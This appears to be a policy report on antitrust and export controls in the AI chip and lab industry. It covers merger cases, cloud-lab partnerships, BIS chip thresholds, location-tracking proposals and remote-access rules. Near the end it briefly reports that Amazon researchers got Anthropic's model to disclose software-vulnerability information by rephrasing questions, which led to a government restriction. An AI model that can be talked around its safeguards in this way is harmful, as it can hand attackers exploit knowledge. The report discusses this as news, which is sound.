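Nvidia gave up its deal to buy Arm in February 2022, and SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion advance payment. Authorities stopped this vertical merger by opposing it in several countries at once, but no court had ruled, so it is unclear whether the FTC would have won. Nvidia came to dominate accelerators even without owning Arm. Stopping the deal did keep Arm's designs under a separate owner, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all used them to build their own server processors. Disputes over access have continued,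 and in 2025 Qualcomm, one of Arm's largest customers, reportedly complained to several authorities that Arm was restricting access to its technology.

### What American courts require as proof

When two competitors merge, American authorities can use market shares to shift the burden of proof to the companies. They cannot do this for a vertical merger, such as AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which the Justice Department sued to stop in 2017.

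AT&T owned the satellite television service DirecTV, and Time Warner owned channels such as CNN and TNT. The Justice Department argued that the merger would let AT&T charge other distributors more for the channels, because a distributor that lost them would lose some customers to DirecTV. It did not expect AT&T to withhold the channels permanently. The economist Carl Shapiro built a bargaining model for the department that predicted an increase of less than 50 cents a month for the average subscriber.

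Time Warner's television business had offered distributors seven-year contracts that let an arbitrator settle price disputes and kept the channels on air in the meantime. Judge Richard Leon approved the merger in June 2018, partly because Shapiro's model ignored this offer and the distributors' existing contracts. Similar mergers had not clearly raised prices. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2019.

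The offer did not cover HBO, Time Warner's premium channel, and in November 2018 HBO disappeared from Dish, DirecTV's main satellite competitor. It was the first blackout in HBO's history and lasted until 2021. AT&T and Dish blamed each other, and one dispute can't prove that the court was wrong.

The FTC did better against Illumina, which makes the DNA-sequencing machines that developers of tests to detect cancer early rely on. Illumina founded one of these developers, Grail, reduced its stake to roughly 12%, and then bought the rest in 2021. In December 2023 an appeals court accepted the FTC's evidence that Illumina could harm Grail's rivals and had more reason to do so once it owned all of Grail. The rivals' tests were still in development, so the same reasoning could also protect an AI lab or chip start-up that has barely begun selling.

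Illumina had offered the other developers 12-year supply contracts on equal terms. The FTC wanted proof that the offer would restore all the competition the merger removed. The court ruled that this was too strict, and that Illumina only had to show that the offer reduced the harm enough for the merger to no longer substantially lessen competition. The court sent the case back to the FTC, but Illumina decided to give up Grail, which became independent again in June 2024.

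Microsoft signed ten-year contracts to supply the game *Call of Duty* to other companies before it defeated the FTC's challenge to its purchase of the publisher Activision. A chip supplier that wanted to buy an AI lab would probably offer similar contracts to rival labs. In a chip shortage, equal prices alone would not help a rival lab much, because it would also need a promised place in the delivery queue and the same help from engineers as the acquired lab. Those terms are harder to write into a contract and check.

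### What officials learned about cloud companies and labs

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two labs, and that the labs had to spend a large part of that money on their partners' cloud services.

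The documents also show what the partners wanted from chip design. One cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. One participant estimated that designing chips together had given the cloud company better value for money. A cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI would need from data centres, and expected this to help it compete. In these examples, the tie helped a challenger in the chip market and gave a large cloud company information that other suppliers lacked.

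One cloud company thought it risked little by building computing capacity for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. Outside suppliers with no other use for the capacity would take a bigger risk. Under at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud. Some partners exchanged engineers, and at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

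The staff warned that partnerships could make it harder for a lab to switch suppliers and make cloud companies more likely to limit computing power for other labs, but they tested neither possibility. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, voted to publish the findings but objected to these warnings. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that part or treat it with "tremendous skepticism", because staff had studied only three partnerships in under a year. This criticism of the predictions is fair, but it does not weaken the evidence from the companies' own documents. Ferguson also said the FTC should make sure large technology companies do not control AI developers to blunt their competition.

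Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether each tie counted as a merger. Under British law, a tie can count if one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which may take much less than half the shares.

| Tie | Date of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Not a merger, because the stake was too small to give Microsoft influence |
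| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but harmless to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the CMA's powers, because Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger, because Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not a new merger, because Microsoft had gained influence in 2019 and not full control since |

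The CMA took 15 months to reach its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI. During that time OpenAI loosened its exclusive cloud contract, which reduced its dependence on Microsoft and made it harder to show that Microsoft controlled it. Joel Bamford, the CMA's director of mergers, warned against taking the decision to mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns, since the CMA had not assessed whether it harmed competition. Germany's competition authority decided in 2023 that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that the deal had not needed approval because OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time.

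The result might differ today. Anthropic's sales are far larger than in 2024. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of a British market and British sales above £350 million, even if the other company is in a different business. The CMA would still have to find that a shareholder without voting rights had material influence.

### Why these ties often escape merger review

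Merger rules are mainly meant to catch changes of control. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before buying voting shares worth more than roughly $130 million. Non-voting shares do not count, and convertible loans usually count only when the lender converts them into shares. Amazon and Google hold most of their interest in Anthropic in these forms. The European Commission can normally review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control, which is why it dropped its merger inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024.

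The US government can sue over a minority stake after the purchase. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and by the 1940s it supplied most of GM's paint. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake was illegal because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. The Court later ordered du Pont to sell the shares. The case is a relevant precedent for challenging a chip supplier's stake in an AI lab, though du Pont's shares carried votes and the order to sell came more than 40 years after the first purchase.

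Licences can escape review too. Nvidia took only a non-exclusive licence from Groq, so control of the start-up has not formally changed hands, and officials would have to show that the licence and the hiring of Groq's leaders together worked like a merger. The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the deal and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. American rules tell officials to ignore any device meant to avoid notification and to judge the substance of the deal, which makes Nvidia's intentions important. But the penalty for failing to notify is only about $53,000 a day:

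$53,000 × 365 ≈ $19 million a year

That is about a thousandth of the deal's reported $20 billion price. Stanciuc describes an order to undo the deal as unlikely.

The CMA treated Microsoft's similar arrangement with Inflection as a merger because Microsoft had taken on most of the team along with its know-how. So a licence combined with hiring can still be reviewed, at least where the law looks at what a business has gained.

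Supply contracts fall under separate rules on exclusive dealing, which require proof that a contract closes off a large share of the market. American courts now rarely object when that share is below about 30% or 40%. Anthropic used about 7% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, so even a contract to buy from only one designer would have closed off too little of the market to break these rules. In the past, courts have counted the combined effect of many similar contracts, an approach that would fit the AI industry better.

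Size thresholds leave another gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warned in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) that partnerships and deals made to hire a company's staff can increase market power without reaching the level that requires notification. The Commission had tried to close this gap by reviewing small deals at the request of national authorities. The EU's highest court stopped the Commission in 2024, ruling that it had no power to block Illumina's purchase of Grail because the national authorities could not have reviewed the purchase themselves. The Commission then had to withdraw a €432 million fine.

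### Investigations of Nvidia

The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers. By October 2026 the department was also asking about Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia could use the site against its rivals, for example by making models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open.

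Nvidia may face a greater risk from its loans and guarantees to smaller cloud companies. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that this financing could expose Nvidia to a lawsuit for anticompetitive conduct. The financing helps new cloud companies buy chips and compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It could also make them dependent on Nvidia and reluctant to buy AMD's chips, much as Dell came to depend on Intel's payments. The Justice Department has not brought charges, and the evidence on whether Nvidia pressured buyers is not public.

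The European Commission has reached one decision on Nvidia's market position, in its review of Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among many GPUs. Italy asked for the review because the deal was too small to go to the Commission automatically. In December 2024 the Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, but it approved the deal without conditions. The deal did not meet the test for harm because customers had other software that worked with Nvidia's chips and Run:ai had only a small share of the market.

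French investigators searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority expressed concern about developers' dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The authority said in July 2026 that the investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The investigation was still open in late October. A ruling would probably be the first anywhere to decide whether Nvidia's ordinary business practices break competition law.

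China's market regulator approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. One of the public conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and made a preliminary finding nine months later that Nvidia had broken the conditions and Chinese competition law. Nvidia replied that the findings concerned its compliance with American export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* that the regulator had still not published final conclusions in December 2026.

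The investigation also gives China leverage in its dispute with the United States over chips, so it is weak evidence about whether Nvidia harmed competition. But it shows that a promise to one government can conflict with orders from another.

The OECD found that its members had taken little enforcement action on AI infrastructure by late 2025, though some investigations were under way. It advised authorities to hire more technical experts and look more closely at partnerships that connect different stages of the supply chain. France hosted a G7 competition summit on AI's key inputs on 4 December 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

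### When a supplier turns a rival away

American law generally lets companies choose their customers, so a chip supplier with its own AI lab may be able to stop selling to another lab. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists three conditions a court set for an exception in an FTC case against Facebook. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, must still sell the same product to similar customers, and must be giving up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to harm competition.

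Slawson applies this to a dominant cloud company. If it cut off every lab except its partner while it had spare capacity it could sell at a profit, the labs should win in court. If it used the capacity to make its own models much better, it would be competing fairly. If it gave the capacity to its own lab and gained hardly anything, Slawson thinks it would probably still win, because improving its model is at least a conceivable reason. Almost any supplier can give that reason during a shortage, so American law protects rival labs least when they are most likely to need it.

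European law is somewhat more favorable to rivals. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a dominant company that has opened a platform to others may break the law by refusing a rival access, even if the rival could survive without it. The ruling could matter for Nvidia's software. Google has also opened its TPUs to outsiders, but its share of accelerators is probably too small for the court to consider it dominant.

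### Proposed remedies

Slawson's main proposal is compute neutrality, which would require a supplier to sell computing power as if it had no AI lab to favour. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a similar rule for AI models. Developers could not unreasonably discriminate on price, speed or quality between similar customers, including their own products.

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example of an AI company refusing to supply a customer because of the customer's ties to a rival involves Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding assistant. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their main competitor, and Anthropic also had its own coding product, Claude Code. The OpenAI deal later collapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology.

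The strongest objection to equal access is that in a shortage somebody must decide who goes without. If ten labs each want all of a supplier's chips, a rule against discrimination does not determine whether the supplier should first serve the largest order, the oldest customer or the highest bidder. The rule could discourage chip designers from working closely with one lab, because that lab would have to share the benefits. A supplier can also have legitimate safety reasons to refuse a customer.

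Equal access has worked for simpler products. After the 1984 break-up of AT&T, local telephone companies had to connect every long-distance company on the same terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to little more than half by the mid-1990s. But AT&T no longer owned the local companies, so they had no reason to favour it. They could also carry more calls much more easily than TSMC can make more chips.

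Authorities could instead limit exclusive supply, as Germany's competition authority did with the gas company E.ON Ruhrgas in 2006. Contracts covering more than 80% of a customer's needs could last at most two years, and those covering 50% to 80% at most four. The authority let the limits expire in 2010 because competition had improved, though new pipeline access rules also contributed to that improvement.

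A rule like Germany's would hardly affect Anthropic. SpaceX, the largest of the five suppliers in the estimate of Anthropic's yearly spending, accounts for about 38% of the total, and none of the chip designers reaches 50%. The rule would affect a smaller lab that rents everything from one cloud company, or a chip start-up's first large customer. The main objection to such limits is that a supplier may build a data centre or design a chip only because one customer has promised to use most of it.

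Limits can also come too late. Microsoft used to charge many computer makers a fee for every computer they shipped, even those running a competitor's operating system. A 1994 settlement with the Justice Department ended this, but Windows kept its dominance because most software already ran on it.

Requiring disclosure would cost less. Slawson proposes making AI companies publish the results of their training runs, so that officials could spot a supplier wasting computing power on its own models while refusing to sell that power. Companies could also be required to report contract prices, delivery dates and minimum commitments. Anthropic's filings include only some of this information.

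Publishing prices can raise them in a market with few suppliers, because each can see when another offers a discount. Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices of ready-mixed concrete in 1993, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and the economists who studied the case thought publication had helped producers avoid undercutting each other. Confidential reports to an authority would largely avoid this problem, but labs could not use the reported prices to bargain.

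The most drastic remedy is separation, which could mean forcing a company to sell its lab, its chip business or its shares in a customer. Separating DeepMind from Google's TPU designers would end their close cooperation, and double marginalisation, in which each company adds its own markup, could return. A milder version keeps one owner but separates the businesses. In 2006 the British telephone company BT agreed to run its local network as a separate division, Openreach, that served competitors on the same terms as BT. Within a few years, competitors were using millions more lines. The regulator, Ofcom, later decided that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's investment plans, and Openreach became a legally separate company.

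In November 2024, after winning a case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the request in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Google's stake in Anthropic is worth far more now, so finding other buyers would be much harder.

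## The record of government controls on AI chips

Competition authorities judge a tie between a chip supplier and an AI lab mainly by its effect on rivals. Governments also want to influence who can build powerful AI, and since 2022 the United States has tried to do this by controlling chips. It wrote most of these controls with merchant chips in mind, whose sale from designer to buyer leaves a record. The controls work differently when a lab designs its own accelerator.

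### Why governments turned to computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for governing AI through its hardware. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, so it came partly from the industry that such controls would cover.

Governments can control computing power more easily than AI's other two technical ingredients, data and algorithms. Anyone who has data or an algorithm can give away a copy and keep the original, which makes both hard to control. Computing power comes from physical chips, so officials can stop a particular buyer from getting them. They can also measure computing power by counting chips and adding up their speeds. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a developer can't easily hide the work. Very few companies can make the chips,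 so a rule has to bind only those firms.

Sastry and colleagues saw three uses for this control. It could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, for instance through an international register of chips. It could steer computing power towards useful projects. It could also help enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run starts. The researchers disagreed among themselves about which of these ideas were desirable.

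They also warned that control over computing power could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever had that control. Better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips, and countries cut off from chips might build their own industries. They recommended that governments leave small-scale computing alone and review the controls regularly.

Akimitsu connects such controls to work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a country at the centre of a trading network can deny others access to it and learn a lot from what passes through it. Custom chips barely reduce the power to deny access, because TSMC makes nearly all of them too. They do more to reduce what officials can learn, because a company that keeps its chips has no buyers for officials to learn about.

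### Export licences and performance thresholds

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to China. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it applies to TSMC in Taiwan.

BIS now measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

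TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The calculation uses the number format that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H200 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so its score is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The strictest controls cover chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and somewhat slower chips whose performance is high enough for their area. Companies based in China need a licence for these chips wherever they want to use them, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally reviews applications with a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains.

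In January 2026 BIS made an exception for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and main memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it now considers applications to export them to China case by case. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, about 1% under the limit, so BIS probably set the limit to fit existing products.

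Chip designers have adapted to each threshold. The 2022 rule also set a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections. In 2023 BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had already restricted, and restricted them too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of only about 2,370 but faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a lot for inference, when a model answers users, so the H20 was much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP. The government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

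A single score describes specialised chips even less well:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits per operation | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 16 | 20,800 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13,400 | 4 | 53,600 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

OpenAI's Jalapeño scores more than three times as high as the H200 but may be unsuitable for training, so an official concerned mainly with who can train frontier models would worry more about the H200. The 2026 limit on memory speed corrects BIS's mistake with the H20, but it counts only conventional memory chips. Groq's and Cerebras's processors hold a model's data on the processor itself, so the limit is a poor measure of how quickly they can answer users. The more designers there are, each with its own balance of arithmetic, memory and networking, the more often BIS will have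 to judge chips individually.

For now, the 2026 exception avoids the problem by excluding captive chips. It covers only chips that were on commercial sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The exclusion does not hurt OpenAI, which has no plans to sell Jalapeño to China.

An American lab needs no export licence to use its own chip in an American data centre, so export-control thresholds hardly affect it at home. A Chinese lab that designs its own chip avoids the controls on buying from Nvidia, but the same controls restrict its access to factories that can make the chip.

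Export licensing is probably one reason why Chinese companies own such a small share of the world's computing power. The controls did not stop Chinese labs from releasing many strong models. They also gave Huawei and Cambricon customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which is the decoupling Sastry and colleagues warned about.

Enforcement has been uneven. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let these subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, although officials disputed that any gap had existed. Companies will find the rule hard to follow when experienced officials disagree about what it means.

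### Records of chips that nobody sells

When Nvidia sells a chip, the sale appears in its revenue, the buyer's accounts and often a customs declaration. Captive chips, which a company designs for its own use, leave no such records, so a government that wants to count them has to ask the designer or the companies that make and package them.

BIS already depends on foundries to enforce its thresholds, and the weakness of this approach became public in 2024. The research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei accelerator, although Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese design company affiliated with the mining-chip maker Bitmain. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

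A foundry may not know how powerful a chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract can forbid the foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that another company may package several processors into a more powerful product. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that smaller chips could also exceed the export-control threshold.

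The 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof, requiring a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is above the threshold unless the foundry has good evidence otherwise. One way to overcome the presumption is for a trusted designer to provide a data sheet showing that the chip is below the limits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Another is for a trusted packaging company to confirm that the finished product has few enough transistors.

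BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Designers from Taiwan and most allied countries could be "authorised" instead if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips. After April 2026 an authorised designer also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied.

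Every quarter, foundries must tell BIS which advanced chips they sold to each authorised designer, and how many, but they don't have to report sales to approved designers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped about 97% of the world's new AI computing power in late 2025, and all four were on the approved list, so the quarterly reports would have covered almost none of that computing power.

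This makes sense for a rule meant to catch smugglers, since Google is unlikely to order TPUs for Huawei under a false name, but it does not help a government that wants to know how much computing power Google has. BIS can require reports on approved designers if it has national security concerns about them, so it could start counting captive chips without building a new system.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the 2025 list because neither had announced a chip. If BIS treats OpenAI as Jalapeño's designer, the foundry would have to report the chips until OpenAI won approval. If it treats Broadcom as the designer, there would be no reports, because Broadcom is already approved. How much BIS learns about a lab's chips could therefore depend on how it views the division of work between the lab and its design partner.

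A government can also make the lab responsible for reporting. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required American developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and companies to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such rules apply whether a lab trains its model on Nvidia's chips or its own. But the lab counts the operations itself, and if it designed the chips and owns the data centre, no other company has figures to check against the lab's.

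### Location checks built into chips

A licence controls only a chip's first destination. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. In early December 2026 negotiators were still deciding whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

The most ambitious method is to "ping" the chip. A server in a known place sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

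greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), it is at most

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Mainland China is farther from Singapore than that, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may simply be busy. Regulators therefore have to decide what happens when a chip answers late or not at all, and how many false alarms they can afford to investigate.

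*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that location checks were feasible at a significant cost. The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they have serious weaknesses that the debate had largely ignored. CSET recommended pings backed by physical inspections. It also proposed that a certified third party run the servers, so that no company would check chips in which it had an interest.

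The bill is less demanding. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the government a year to require some security mechanism, which could be pings or only periodic audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that audits on a predictable schedule give a dishonest owner time to prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The comparison is fair, though Rehman claims no expertise in law.

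The debate over the bill also shows how much regulators depend on chip designers for technical facts. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his claim from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim. But in December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according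 to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Custom chips give lawmakers more designers to persuade. Based on late-2025 shipments, a system adopted by Nvidia alone would cover about 66% of new computing power. Adding Google would raise this to 87%, then AMD to 92% and Amazon to 97%. Dealing with these four companies, all American, would be only somewhat harder than dealing with one. A lab's first chip could be a bigger problem. Designers have to include a secure place for the secret key before tape-out, and OpenAI's Jalapeño passed that stage before Congress had decided anything. OpenAI could add software checks later, but they would be less secure.

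There is also less need to track captive chips. A smuggled H200 is useful to almost anyone because Nvidia's software is easy to get and many engineers know it, whereas a stolen Jalapeño would be hard to use without OpenAI's software and matching racks. Captive chips sit in a small number of very large data centres, which makes them easier to inspect. Google's TPUs also fit this description until Google began selling them to outsiders, which made them more like merchant chips.

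Location tracking could also push some countries towards Huawei, even if it worked as intended. Buyers abroad may suspect that American accelerators that report their location can also be shut down remotely. Bitmain's mining machines contained code that would have let the company shut them down this way. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden "backdoors", which Nvidia denied.

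### Customer checks by cloud companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

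The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrowed this freedom. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence, even if it bought the chips legally for another purpose.

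Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, which in H200s is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit would be 200 Blackwell Ultras or about 758 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. DeepSeek trained its best-known model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, so 758 of them would have taken about five months. Whether the limit is low enough therefore depends on whether BIS wants to prevent such training or only slow it down.

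Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network. BIS considers these systems harmless, but they can run on the same chips as a language model, so someone will have to check how the chips are used. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. There is no record yet of how well the rule works.

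The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American lab could therefore install its own accelerators in Malaysia without a licence, but BIS would learn about them, though it often doesn't learn about chips that stay in the United States.

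These controls rely on a seller who can check the customer. Google DeepMind uses its parent's data centres, so no outside company sees how much computing power it uses. Anthropic rents from several suppliers. Each knows roughly how many chips Anthropic uses in its data centres and how much electricity they draw, but none knows the total. OpenAI will still have outside hosts, such as Microsoft, for its Jalapeño chip. A lab that designs its own chip needs an outside provider unless it also owns the data centres, and a large lab may eventually do both.

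Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest when they monitor AI labs. They earn money from the customers they are supposed to check, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with some of the labs they host. Sastry and colleagues suggested ways to monitor computing jobs without exposing their contents, but thought some of the technology they discussed still needed basic research. Until it is ready, a rule requiring cloud companies to report on labs could give those companies more information about their competitors.

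### Stopping a company's models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could use export controls against an AI lab without restricting its chips. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic took both offline for everyone, probably because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users overnight. Access returned on 1 July.

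According to media reports described by Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, the trigger was a discovery by Amazon researchers that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, though some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the flaws minor and argued that rival models could produce the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code.

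Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, its main supplier of Trainium chips, a seller of Claude and a competitor. Its motives are unknown. It may have been alarmed by what its researchers found, and it had a lot to lose, since its stake in Anthropic had produced more than half of its record profit the previous quarter. But one analyst interviewed by Roytburg thought that Amazon, which was behind in the race to build frontier models, would lose little if the leader had a setback. A supplier with such ties has the access to find a lab's weaknesses and the standing to report them to the government.

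The order targeted Anthropic's models, so only Anthropic had to comply. To stop the company through its hardware, officials would have had to deal with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and would have left those companies with idle data centres. The order did not depend on which chips Anthropic used, and it would have worked just as quickly whether Anthropic had designed all of its accelerators or none.

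Its weakness was the process. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, complained that nothing about how the government made such decisions was open or public. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. With chip thresholds, a company can at least use a published number to work out whether it needs a licence.

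On 29 September 2026 the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

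Of these six companies, Nvidia sells chips to the other five, which all design accelerators or have announced plans to do so. The government could reach an agreement with both the leading chip company and its main customers because there were so few of them. The commitments are too new to judge. They are voluntary, but since June every signatory has known that the government can act without an agreement.

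### Whether a few large firms are easier to supervise

There is a reasonable case that a concentrated AI industry is easier to regulate. A regulator can bring six companies together more easily than sixty. Aguirre suggested in 2024 that a concentrated supply chain could make it easier to agree on industry standards, and that integrated companies might be better placed to meet strict privacy and cybersecurity rules. If one company designs the chips, owns the data centres and trains the models, an auditor can ask it which chips it has, where they are and what they are used for. To learn the same about Anthropic, the auditor would have to ask many suppliers.

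But although an integrated company is easier to question, its answers are harder to check unless the auditor can inspect its data centres. When a lab buys from an outside supplier, both companies keep records of the deal, which is how outsiders discovered that Amazon and Anthropic had put different values on the same loans. When Google's chip team supplies Google DeepMind, there is only one set of books. Aguirre also noted that vertical integration could make it harder to enforce rules on reporting key inputs such as computing power.

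Large companies also usually know more than their regulators. BIS relies on a designer's data sheet to learn what a chip can do. If Foster is right, Nvidia and its trade association told Congress different things about location tracking. A government can reduce this disadvantage by hiring engineers or paying independent laboratories. It can also check companies' claims against each other, so it learns more when there are several chip designers. If AMD said it could build location checks at a modest cost, Nvidia would find it hard to argue that nobody could.

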